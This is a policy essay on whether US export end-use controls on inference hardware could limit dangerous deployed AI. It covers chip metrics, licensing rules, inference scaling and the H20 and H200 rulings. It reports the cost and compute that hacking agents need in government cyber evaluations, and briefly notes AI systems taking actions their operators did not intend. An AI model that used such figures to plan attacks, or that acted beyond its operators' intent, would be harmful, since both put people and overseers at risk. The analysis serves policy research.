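# Could End-Use Controls on Inference Hardware Limit Dangerous Deployed AI?

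## What is an end-use control, and what is inference hardware?

An export control is a rule that requires a seller to get a government's permission before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Most export controls depend on what the good is and where it is going, but an end-use control depends on what the buyer will do with it. For example, an ordinary office computer may need no license if it is going to a brewery but need one if it is going to a nuclear weapons laboratory. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, runs the controls on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military or otherwise dangerous uses. In October 2022, BIS restricted sales of the most powerful artificial intelligence chips to China. A year later, BIS (2023) restated the aim as limiting exports that would advance China's "military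 modernization and surveillance efforts".

Inference means running a trained AI model, and inference hardware is the chips that do it. Whether an end-use control on those chips could stop dangerous AI from running depends partly on the law and partly on how the chips work.

### Training, inference and the chips that do both

A large language model is a file of numbers, called weights, that determine its output for a given input. In training, developers pass enormous quantities of text through the model and adjust the weights slightly after each batch to improve its predictions. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips and lasts weeks or months. In inference, the weights stay fixed and the model answers a prompt, usually within seconds. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can run inference without the developer's training equipment.

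Training and inference both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. An accelerator is a chip built for that arithmetic, with thousands of small units working side by side. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which Nvidia and others first sold for drawing images on screens. Google designs its own kind, the tensor processing unit (TPU). In *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, a survey from Google, Ma and Patterson (2026) report that data centers use GPUs and TPUs for both training and inference. Inference versions have historically been scaled-down training systems, with fewer chips or less memory, and as of January 2026 nobody had designed a GPU or TPU solely for running language models. So anyone who gets such a chip under a license for inference has a chip that can also train models.

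Some newer accelerators do specialize. *Rethinking Heterogeneous System Disaggregation for Subquadratic Attention* (2026) describes one from the company Groq that keeps a model's working data in fast on-chip memory and spreads the model over many chips. Groq and another firm, Cerebras, started with on-chip memory alone, but according to Ma and Patterson, language models soon outgrew it and both firms had to add external memory.

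### Why memory matters more for inference and links more for training

Inference has two phases, which place different demands on a chip. In prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once. It uses each weight it fetches from memory for many tokens (words or pieces of words), so its arithmetic speed limits how fast it works, much as in training. In decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time because each token depends on the last, and the chip has to read the weights again for each token. According to *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026), the chip performs only about two operations per byte of weights it reads during decode.

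Nvidia's H200 illustrates this imbalance. According to Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, a vendor's article, the chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, performs 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and moves data between memory and processors at 4.8 terabytes a second (its memory bandwidth). Suppose a model has 100 gigabytes of weights and needs all of them for each token. Reading the weights takes about 21 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes about a fifth of a millisecond. For a single user, the chip can therefore produce at most about 48 tokens a second. Its arithmetic units are idle about 99 percent of the time, so doubling their speed would gain almost nothing. Doubling the bandwidth would nearly double the output.

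Operators recover part of the waste by batching, which means serving many users together so that the chip reads the weights once for all of them. But each conversation also has its own key-value cache, a stored record of the text so far that grows with the length of the exchange. The chip has to read every cache separately, so one part of the work stays limited by bandwidth however large the batch, as *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) explains. According to *FengHuang* (2025), Qwen3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has to move roughly 100 times as much data per operation in decode as in prefill. Memory size also matters, because a model too big for one chip's memory needs several chips to run at a useful speed.

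Training depends more than inference on the links between chips. Thousands of accelerators each process a share of the data, then exchange large volumes of results before the next step can begin. Inference on older, smaller models usually needed only one chip. This difference is smaller for large models, whose weights are spread over many chips during inference too, but Ma and Patterson note that the messages in decode are small and frequent, so delay matters more than the volume of data.

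Chip restrictions can thus hamper training while leaving inference nearly untouched, and Nvidia's products for China followed that pattern. After BIS controlled the A100 and H100 chips in 2022, Nvidia sold China the A800 and H800, with links slowed to 400 gigabytes a second. When BIS controlled those as well, Nvidia released the H20, which has less computing power than the H100 but memory bandwidth suited to inference. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) recounts this history and adds that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model, so the slower links, though a handicap, evidently did not prevent training.

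### How US rules measure a chip

The main yardstick in the American rules is total processing performance, or TPP. The formula appears in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the official text of that year's revision:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate operations the chip could in theory perform each second. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The industry counts it as two operations, which is where the 2 comes from. The bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. If the chip contains several processing units, the exporter adds up their scores.

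The H200's 989.5 trillion operations a second equal 494.75 MacTOPS, so its TPP is 2 × 494.75 × 16, or 15,832. Many chips work faster on shorter numbers, and multiplying by bit length keeps the choice of length from raising or lowering the TPP merely because of that difference in speed. In BIS's example, 600 trillion operations a second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both give a TPP of 4,800. If a chip's TPP differs between bit lengths, the highest value counts. Exporters must use the chip's speed on dense tables of numbers, not the higher speed that some datasheets list for sparse tables, where the chip can skip many zeros.

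The TPP formula does not include memory or links. It measures arithmetic capacity, which is mostly idle during decode, so two chips with equal scores can differ severalfold in how fast they run a model. BIS (2026) partly addressed this when it set out which chips could get a more lenient license review for China, by limiting "total DRAM bandwidth", the speed of a chip's main memory, as well as TPP. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, explains both measures mainly in terms of training, although bandwidth affects inference at least as directly.

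### Three triggers for a license

To find out whether it needs a license, a firm must establish what the item is, where it will end up, and who will use it for what. BIS's *What is a reexport?*, a guide for foreign companies, sets out this procedure, and three kinds of control correspond to it.

A list-based control depends on the item and its destination. Entry 3A090 on the Commerce Control List, BIS's catalogue of dual-use items, covers AI chips. Under the 2023 version of the entry, exporting a data-center chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more to China required a license. The H200's TPP is more than three times that. Exporting one to a Shanghai hospital for reading X-rays would have required a license, just as exporting one to an army laboratory would.

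An end-user control applies because of who the recipient is. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign organizations that it considers a risk to national security or foreign policy, including the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei. A supplier may need a license to sell Huawei goods that an unlisted company could buy without one. Such a control works only if the list names the right organizations. In 2020 Huawei sold its Honor business to a Chinese government consortium. The Congressional Research Service found that Honor could resume dealing with American suppliers because BIS had not listed it.

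An end-use control restricts an export because of what the item will be used for. For example, the nuclear rule in the Export Administration Regulations' *Commerce and Foreign Trade* requires a license to export any item under US jurisdiction to a non-exempt country if the exporter knows it will be used in certain nuclear activities. BIS's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls* similarly requires a license for a wide range of chips, many of them far below the 3A090 threshold, if the seller knows they will go into a supercomputer in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

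In practice, a single rule can mix these kinds of control. One paragraph of the same supercomputer regulation depends on where the buyer's parent company has its headquarters, which is a fact about the user, not the use. The newest rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), is also a mixture. In force since November 19, it covers chips for foreign data centers that supply significant computing power over a network to companies from embargoed countries. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) classes it as an end-use control, but whether it applies depends largely on the nationality of the data center's customers. BIS presents the measure as a way to impede the training of advanced models.

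### Licenses, reexports and what the seller knows

A license is BIS's authorization for a particular export or other regulated transaction. A transaction that requires a license can still be approved. BIS reviews some applications with a presumption of approval, some with a presumption of denial and some case by case, and it can attach conditions to the licenses it grants.

The duty still applies after a good leaves the United States. BIS's *Reexport* defines a reexport as a shipment of an item under US jurisdiction from one foreign country to another. A dealer in Malaysia who sends American accelerators on to China is reexporting them and needs a license, as an exporter in California would. US jurisdiction also extends to some goods that foreign factories make with American technology. The regulations cover in-country transfers too, which are changes of user or use within one foreign country.

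A list-based requirement applies whatever the seller believes about the customer's plans, but an end-use requirement generally applies only if the seller has "knowledge". Any attempt to control chips by use therefore depends heavily on what that word means. BIS's *Definitions of Terms*, in the version current in August 2026, includes positive knowledge that something is so or is substantially certain to happen. It also includes "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence", which officials may infer from a person's conscious disregard or willful avoidance of facts. NYU Compliance and Enforcement, a blog on corporate law enforcement, describes this awareness as an equal alternative to actual knowledge.

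Suppose a three-week-old trading company orders 2,000 accelerators, will not name the data center and wants delivery to a freight forwarder. A seller who deliberately asks no questions is not protected from liability, though one who asks and receives a false but credible answer may well be. BIS publishes "red flags" that should prompt inquiry, but the Congressional Research Service concludes that the knowledge standard limits how far firms are liable for the end use of their exports. BIS's *Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2004) proposed a stricter test based on what a reasonable person would have known, with "more likely than not" replacing "high probability", but the definition still uses the older phrase.

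Under the supercomputer regulation, BIS can notify a company that a particular sale needs a license because the risk of a forbidden use is too high, even if the seller suspects nothing. Without such a notice, the control depends on what the seller knows at the time of shipment. This suits AI chips poorly because an accelerator can answer a hospital's questions in the morning and run a hacking tool in the afternoon, without being modified or moved. The new use may legally require whoever then holds the chip to seek a license, but the original seller, who had no reason to expect it, is no longer involved.

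### Dangerous capabilities and who might deploy them

A dangerous deployed capability is a model's ability to cause serious harm while someone is running it, using the tools and computing power that person provides. One is cyberattack, which involves finding and exploiting flaws in software. Another is help with biological or chemical weapons, especially help that makes up for a user's lack of training. A third is military and intelligence use, which includes choosing targets, analyzing intercepted messages and watching a population. The last is running many agents at once. An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser, and an operator can run as many copies as the hardware can support. A hundred thousand competent agents working together could do harm that a single agent could not.

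Four kinds of people and organizations might deploy such capabilities, and they get computing power in different ways. An individual misuser, acting alone or with a friend or two, uses a model that a company hosts or runs an open-weight model (one whose weights are public) on a home computer, and buys at most a few chips at retail. A criminal or terrorist group has money and a division of labor, and can rent servers under false names or buy equipment through intermediaries.

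A rival state and its companies can order accelerators by the thousand, set up front companies abroad, pay for a domestic chip industry and refuse entry to inspectors. Current US chip rules are aimed mainly at such actors, who are also the hardest to supervise. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assessed twenty ways of governing AI at the inference stage, sorting adversaries by their capability and by whether they develop, deploy, modify or merely use a model. Some commercial technology already exists for fifteen of these methods, but none of the twenty was adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

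The remaining kind is an AI company that holds its chips lawfully, with a license where it needs one, and means no harm. Its own deployment causes harm because a customer misuses the service unnoticed, or because an AI system takes actions that nobody at the company intended. No chip has been diverted, and no seller has ignored a warning sign. If the company's data centers are in the United States and it bought its chips there, there may have been no export to control.

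## How much does a deployed model's capability depend on computing power?

A limit on inference hardware restricts how many tokens an operator can process in a day but doesn't change the model. An operator that loses half its chips can use less computing power on each task, run fewer tasks at once, or wait twice as long for the same work. The faster capability falls as the operator cuts back, the more danger the limit removes.

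### Depth and breadth

Depth is the computing power an operator spends on one task, and breadth is the number of copies of the model running at once. A criminal group that can process a billion tokens a day could give 1,000 tasks a million tokens each, or 20 tasks 50 million each. Sending personalized fraudulent emails to thousands of people takes breadth and hardly any depth, while breaking into one corporate network may take a lot of depth.

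The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord points out in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that the more computing power a model uses on each task, the fewer tasks the same chips can handle. Once a developer has trained a leading model, it can use the training chips to run copies of it, perhaps millions according to one industry estimate Ord cites. If each task needs 100 times as much inference, those chips can handle only 1 percent as many tasks.

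*Our latest work*, a list of recent findings on AI trends from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Epoch AI's index of inference performance includes memory and the links between chips, which the TPP formula omits, so a regulator counting only TPP would have missed much of that growth. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives an upper estimate that nearly 2 billion agents could soon exist if they run on cheap models.

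Breadth falls in proportion to the number of chips, so an operator with a hundredth of the hardware can run a hundredth as many copies. The effect on depth is harder to predict because it depends on how models use extra computing power.

### How a model turns computing power into better answers

Inference-time scaling means getting better results from the same model by using more computing power on each task. The simplest method is long reasoning, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The model reads what it has already written as it produces each new token, so it can build on partial results, catch mistakes and try another approach. OpenAI's o1, released in late 2024, was an early model that worked this way.

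An agent repeatedly writes a command, reads the computer's response and decides what to do next. On a long job, the accumulated text eventually exceeds what the model can take in at once. The operator's software then replaces the early part with a summary, a step called context compaction, and the agent continues.

Another method is repeated sampling, in which the operator runs the same task several times from scratch and keeps the best result. If each attempt has an independent probability p of success, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is:

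P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If a model has a 5 percent chance of succeeding at a task on each attempt, it has a 40 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts and a more than 99 percent chance in a hundred. The real gain is usually smaller because attempts by the same model tend to fail for the same reasons, and more attempts don't help if the model has no chance of success. The operator also has to recognize a success. A hacker can do this easily by seeing whether the attack gets into the target, but someone who asks a model for help with a biological weapon may be unable to check the answer without laboratory work.

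An operator can also set up a team of agents by dividing a problem among many copies of a model, which try different approaches and send each other messages. Periodically, a person or another model collects the most useful partial results and passes them on to the other copies. This lets the operator use more copies to get further on one task, rather than to do more tasks at once.

These methods depend on hardware in different ways. Adding chips does little to speed up a single long chain of reasoning, because the model must generate each token before starting the next. Repeated samples can run simultaneously on many chips or one after another on a few. An operator with few chips can therefore often get the same result by waiting longer, and is most limited when the task is urgent or needs thousands of agents.

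### Trading inference for training

Several governments have used the computing power spent on training to decide which models to regulate. The European Union's AI Act, for example, has a threshold of 10^25 operations. Ord argues that inference-time scaling could undermine such thresholds, because an operator could make a model below the threshold perform like one above it.

The argument starts from earlier research on how the two kinds of computing power substitute for each other. In that research, ten times more inference often improved performance as much as 0.5 to 1 order of magnitude more pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training. (An order of magnitude is a factor of ten.) Ord suggests a rule of thumb within that range:

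effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

If a model trained with 10^24 operations is given 10,000 times (four orders of magnitude) more inference, it should perform like one trained with about 6 × 10^26 operations, since 24 + (0.7 × 4) = 26.8. Ord rounds the result to 10^27. The model's training would use a tenth of the operations set by the European threshold, but it would perform like a model trained with about sixty times the threshold.

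By the same rule, if a hardware limit forces an actor to cut the computing power for each task a hundredfold, the actor loses roughly 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 effective orders of magnitude. That is like using a model trained with a twenty-fifth of the computing power. The actor could avoid this loss by running 1 percent as many tasks, each with the original amount of computing power.

Ord warns that many methods of inference-time scaling plateau, after which more computing power does not help. Giving a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times its usual inference might waste most of it. But developers were already finding ways to delay the plateau. OpenAI had demonstrated its o3 model using 10,000 times as much computing power as o1-mini, its smallest reasoning model.

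Ord's argument has mixed implications for chip controls. If dangerous performance requires heavy inference, stolen or public weights are less useful to someone without the hardware to run them, and controls on that hardware become more powerful. However, operators can spread inference over many sites more easily than training, so governments would find it harder to detect by watching the largest data centers. Ord also observes that training thresholds regulate "dangerous objects, not dangerous uses of objects". A threshold that counted inference would depend on how someone was using a model, and end-use controls face the same difficulty.

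*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) challenges the claim that inference could make training thresholds ineffective. Ruiloba Portilla wrote the paper as a governance fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose governance team has proposed an international ban on training runs above 10^24 operations. The paper is not an official statement of the institute's position. It groups published test results by how much computing power was used to train the models and how many tokens they used in the test. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, the best models in the 10^24 group needed 1.6 million tokens to match the score that the best models in the 10^25 group reached with 111,300.

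The gap between 111,300 and 1.6 million is a factor of about 14, or 1.2 orders of magnitude. Ruiloba Portilla describes it as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would match Ord's figure almost exactly, since 1 ÷ 1.4 is about 0.7. With a gap of 1.2, inference substitutes for training slightly better than Ord's rule predicts. Models with less training also tend to be smaller and need less arithmetic per token, which would narrow the gap in computing power further.

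The disagreement is therefore about how far extra tokens can substitute for training. Ruiloba Portilla found that scores flattened beyond a certain number of tokens in every period studied, and that models with more training did better at any given token budget. If so, a developer could use more tokens to make up for a tenfold shortfall in training, but probably not a thousandfold one. The data also offer Ord some support, because on most of the tests the number of tokens a model could use before its score peaked had grown over time.

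The results also varied by task. Ruiloba Portilla compared two OpenAI models released on the same day. Training the larger one had taken nine times as much computing power. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from each extra token. On tau2-bench, which tests tool use in customer service, the smaller model gained more.

### Success rates at different token budgets

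Better evidence comes from running the same model with different amounts of computing power. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has done this mainly on hacking tasks. In the shorter ones, called capture-the-flag challenges, an agent must find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. A program checks the text, so scoring requires no human judgment.

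In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported experiments with the security company Irregular. AISI let agents use up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular let them take up to 1,000 turns. Recent models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allowed. Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Agents solved about 8 percent of AISI's tasks with a budget of 50 million tokens but not with 10 million.

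An AISI run with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Even if a hardware control made computing power a hundred times more expensive, the average run would cost about $1,000, which many criminal groups could still afford.

One such run would also need little hardware. The H200 chip described earlier can generate at most about 48 tokens a second for one user of a model with 100 gigabytes of weights. Even if the agent had to generate all 50 million tokens at that speed, a single chip would finish in about 12 days. In practice, much of an agent's token budget is text that it reads, which a chip processes faster. A larger model would need several chips.

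AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in mid-2026, expresses the effect as a change in time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time. Task length is measured by how long a human expert would take. Raising the budget twentyfold, from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, increased the estimated horizon about sevenfold for the leading models, from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours, and about sixfold for another recent model, from about 40 minutes to 4 hours.

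The 14-hour figure is less certain than the others because it exceeds the length of every task in this set. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more.

AISI also uses cyber ranges, simulated networks that an agent has to attack in many steps. One of them, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. With up to 100 million, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three. The agents started with access to the network and nobody was defending it, so a real attack could be considerably harder.

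More tokens cannot make up for every weakness in a model. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) found that an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, stopped making progress on "The Last Ones" well before it used up its budget, apparently because it lacked the necessary ability. On the capture-the-flag tasks, by contrast, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens.

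McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, also tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. They gave every model the same tools, let it answer more than once, and ran each task ten times. In half the runs, they told the model whether each answer was right. The table shows the average gain from raising the token budget above what evaluators usually allow. It also compares one long run with ten shorter runs with the same total budget.

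| Benchmark | Usual budget → raised budget (tokens) | Gain in points | Success with one long run | Success with ten shorter runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million → 10 million | 11.7 | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 → 5 million | 11.9 | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million → 10 million | 1.3 | 65.7% | 72.0% |
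| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million → 30 million | 0.3 | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 → 10 million | 0.3 | 50.1% | 78.4% |

Gains on the two software benchmarks were small partly because their usual budgets are already generous. AISI reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25 percent. On HealthBench, models stopped improving within a budget of 16,000 tokens, though ten separate attempts often produced a better answer than one. The last column counts a task as solved if any of the ten runs succeeded, so a user would still have to identify the successful run.

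Feedback made a large difference on some tasks. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the model answer repeatedly raised its score by 25.2 points when it was told whether each answer was correct, but by only 9.3 when it was not. AISI suggests that extra computing power helps most where agents can check their own work, as in programming, hacking and mathematics. If so, a limit on depth would reduce the danger from hacking more than the danger from tasks where an agent cannot test its answer, such as writing advice on chemical weapons. However, none of these experiments measured weapons advice.

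AISI found that in hacking and software engineering, the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, and reaches billions for a week's work. In MirrorCode, a benchmark that asks models to rebuild existing programs from scratch, one model used up to a billion tokens on work that would take an engineer weeks. The best model had scored 56 percent by July, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). For tasks this long, the number of chips available to an actor begins to matter even for a single task.

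### Ten thousand agents on one problem

OpenAI used inference at very large scale to work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smoothly moving fluid in these equations could reach infinite speed. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents proved that it could, under a smooth outside force (OpenAI, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, 2026).

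OpenAI first assigned groups of agents to different versions of several famous problems. About 100 agents solved a related problem, on the Euler equations for fluids without viscosity, in roughly 50 hours. Staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, used OpenAI's Codex software to gather the best ideas from each, and passed those ideas on. The successful group, which had about 10,000 agents working at once, found the solution 88 hours after the first agents started. Checking the proof by computer took another 17 hours.

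The Navier–Stokes effort used about 130 billion output tokens, or 13 million per agent if the successful group produced them all. The per-agent figure is ordinary for AISI's tests. The effort was large because of the number of agents and the 2.7 million messages they exchanged.

OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The software developer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion output tokens OpenAI used on all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of its GPT-6 Astra model. At that price, the tokens used on Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million.

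By a rough calculation, such a project might need hundreds or thousands of chips. Producing 130 billion tokens in 88 hours means producing about 410,000 tokens a second. With the 100-gigabyte model from the earlier example, an H200 serving one agent at a time would produce 48 tokens a second, so the project would need about 8,500 chips. If each chip could serve 20 agents at nearly the same speed, about 430 would be enough. The true number could be much higher, because OpenAI's model may be much larger and the agents also had to read text.

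Someone with a hundredth of OpenAI's hardware could in principle do the same work in 8,800 hours, or about a year. The delay might not matter to a mathematician, but it could stop an attacker whose target fixes its software every month. The comparison also assumes the attacker has an equally good model. OpenAI used one that it calls significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and switched to a further-trained version partway through. It is therefore unclear from this result how much of the success came from the number of agents. The Euler proof suggests that a hundred agents can sometimes be enough.

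### How long would a hardware limit last?

The cost of reaching a given level of performance is falling fast, which weakens any fixed limit on hardware. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 that cost has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter, or about 13-fold a year.

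*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) compares what it cost two models to score 75 percent on GPQA Diamond. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could do it for an average of 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did it for 0.04 cents. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) puts that decline at roughly 725-fold. This decline is unusually steep, since the average trend would give a fall of about 47-fold in 18 months.

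Suppose a control cuts an actor's budget for computing power by a factor C, while the cost of a given capability falls by a factor r each year. The time until the actor can again afford what it could before the cut is:

delay in years = log C ÷ log r

With a 13-fold annual fall, a hundredfold cut causes a delay of log 100 ÷ log 13 = 2 ÷ 1.11, or about 1.8 years. A tenfold cut would cause a delay of about 11 months. The calculation assumes that the trend continues and that the actor in question benefits from it.

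Estimates of how fast the price of a given level of AI performance is falling vary widely with the benchmark and the method. Epoch AI found declines from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the task and the level of performance. Ruiloba Portilla's median estimate, for a different set of tests, was 73-fold. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a slower fall of 5-fold to 10-fold a year. Better algorithms accounted for about 3-fold of that, and cheaper hardware and competition between companies accounted for much of the rest.

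| Annual fall in cost | Delay from a tenfold cut | Delay from a hundredfold cut |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold (algorithms alone) | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 5-fold | 1.4 years | 2.9 years |
| 13-fold | 0.9 years | 1.8 years |
| 73-fold | 0.5 years | 1.1 years |

The 3-fold row may be the most relevant to an actor that a control keeps from buying new chips. Such an actor can use more efficient models but not better hardware, so a hundredfold cut could hold it back for about four years. An actor that can rent new chips abroad or use a company's hosted model benefits from the full decline in price.

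The actor also needs access to the more efficient models. Many of the cheapest, including GPT-5.6 Luna, run only on their developers' services. An actor who wants to avoid a developer's supervision has to wait for an open-weight model of similar quality. In July 2026 AISI found that leading open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The actor would face that wait even without a hardware control, which would add a further delay.

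Falling costs also affect actors differently. An individual or criminal group may need only a fixed level of capability, such as enough to break into a hospital's network, and once that level becomes affordable, the control no longer prevents the attack. But if two competing states benefit equally from falling costs, the one with a hundredth of the computing power can still run only a hundredth as many agents of the same quality.

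## What do US chip rules already say about running models?

US export rules limit who can buy powerful chips but contain very little about what a lawful owner may run on them. When BIS first restricted AI chips in 2022, it based the limits on processing speed and the speed of connections between chips, which matter most for training. It began to restrict memory bandwidth, which matters most for inference, only in late 2024. BIS's January 2026 rule on selling chips like the H200 to China mentions inference but mainly restricts who may use the chips.

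### Thresholds from 2022 to 2024

Under the October 2022 rule, a chip needed a license for China if it scored at least 4,800 on what is now the TPP scale and could also exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips. Nvidia avoided the rule with the A800 and H800 by slowing only the links between chips. A model small enough for one chip ran about as well on these versions as on the originals.

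In October 2023, BIS dropped link speed and added performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by its area in square millimeters. This stopped sellers from avoiding the rule by replacing one large chip with several small ones. The rule covered a data-center chip that met any of these tests:

- a TPP of at least 4,800
- a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2

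None of the tests included memory. In December 2024, BIS restricted sales to China of high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and give most accelerators their bandwidth. Chinese chipmakers need this memory for their own accelerators, and according to the Congressional Research Service, some experts consider it a key chokepoint. But a Chinese company could still get this memory inside a finished Nvidia chip, the H20.

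### The H20

Nvidia announced the H20 in November 2023, weeks after the new thresholds. The table compares its widely reported specifications with Nvidia's published figures for the H100 and H200.

| | H100 | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | 989.5 | 148 | 989.5 |
| TPP | 15,832 | 2,368 | 15,832 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 80 | 96 | 141 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 3.35 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
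| Link speed (gigabytes per second) | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| 16-bit operations per byte read from memory | 295 | 37 | 206 |

The H20's TPP is just under 2,400. Its area is about 814 square millimeters, which gives a density of 2.9, also just under the limit of 3.2. It has 15 percent of the H100's arithmetic speed but 19 percent more memory bandwidth than the H100. Because BIS no longer counted link speed, Nvidia could give the H20 the full 900 gigabytes a second, more than twice the H800's speed.

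For training, a buyer would need almost seven H20s to match the arithmetic of one H100. But the H20 can be faster for inference. If a model has 50 gigabytes of weights and serves one user, reading the weights once per token limits the restricted H100 to 67 tokens a second and the permitted H20 to 80.

The H100 regains its advantage when many people use the model at the same time. If the weights are 8-bit numbers, the H20's arithmetic becomes the bottleneck at about 37 simultaneous users, which caps its output at roughly 3,000 tokens a second. The H100 can serve about 295 users before it reaches the same bottleneck, and it can produce nearly 20,000 tokens a second. These figures leave out the key-value caches, which favor the H20 because they add more memory reading than arithmetic. The H20 is therefore better suited to a few long tasks, such as a long hacking attempt by a single agent, than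 to a popular chatbot.

In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the H20 to China. According to Nvidia's filing to investors, the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, link speed or a combination of the two. The government said it was addressing the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. In effect, it responded to a concern about end use by controlling a type of chip, whoever was buying it.

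The restriction lasted only until August 2025, when BIS approved sales of the H20 and a comparable AMD chip, the MI308, on terms that gave the US government 15 percent of the proceeds. The Congressional Research Service pointed out two possible legal obstacles: the Constitution prohibits taxes on exports, and a statute bars BIS from charging fees for licenses. China then raised security concerns about the H20. In November 2025, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that large orders had "never materialized", citing geopolitics and stronger competition in China, according to Motley Fool's *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript, November 19, 2025 (NVDA)* (2025). Because BIS had already approved the sales, the license requirement alone cannot explain the lack of large orders.

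### A global limit and a warning about Chinese models

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a much broader measure, the AI Diffusion Rule. It divided countries into three groups. The United States and 18 partners could trade chips without licenses. For most other countries, the rule would have limited the total computing power each company could bring in, with a separate program for approved data centers. China, Russia and others in the third group faced a presumption of denial.

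Two parts of the rule directly affected inference. BIS could have used the limits on total computing power to restrict how many agents a company could run, whatever mix of weaker and stronger chips the company bought. The rule also restricted exports of the most advanced closed models' weights, which anyone would need to run a copy. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, days before most of its requirements were due to apply.

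In guidance announced at the same time, BIS warned companies about letting American chips be used to train and run Chinese AI models. The accompanying policy statement dealt more narrowly with training. For example, a company might need a license to supply chips to a foreign data center if it knew the center would train a model for a Chinese firm and the model would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Running an existing model for the same purpose could still fall under the general rules on military and weapons uses, but the statement did not explain when a chip supplier would be responsible for it.

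A second, far stricter warning that month concerned Huawei's Ascend AI chips. BIS had concluded that Huawei developed them in violation of US controls, and it warned that using them would also violate those controls. The warning covered both training and inference, and it depended on the chip's origin rather than the model's purpose. A company could therefore be at risk for running a harmless translation model on an Ascend chip. The warning would not apply to a company running a hacking agent on a lawfully bought H20.

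### The January 2026 rule

President Trump announced on December 8, 2025 that Nvidia and AMD could sell H200 and MI325X chips to China if the US government received 25 percent, according to the legal news service JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the policy into effect on January 15, 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Chips like these still need a license, but BIS now reviews applications case by case instead of presuming denial.

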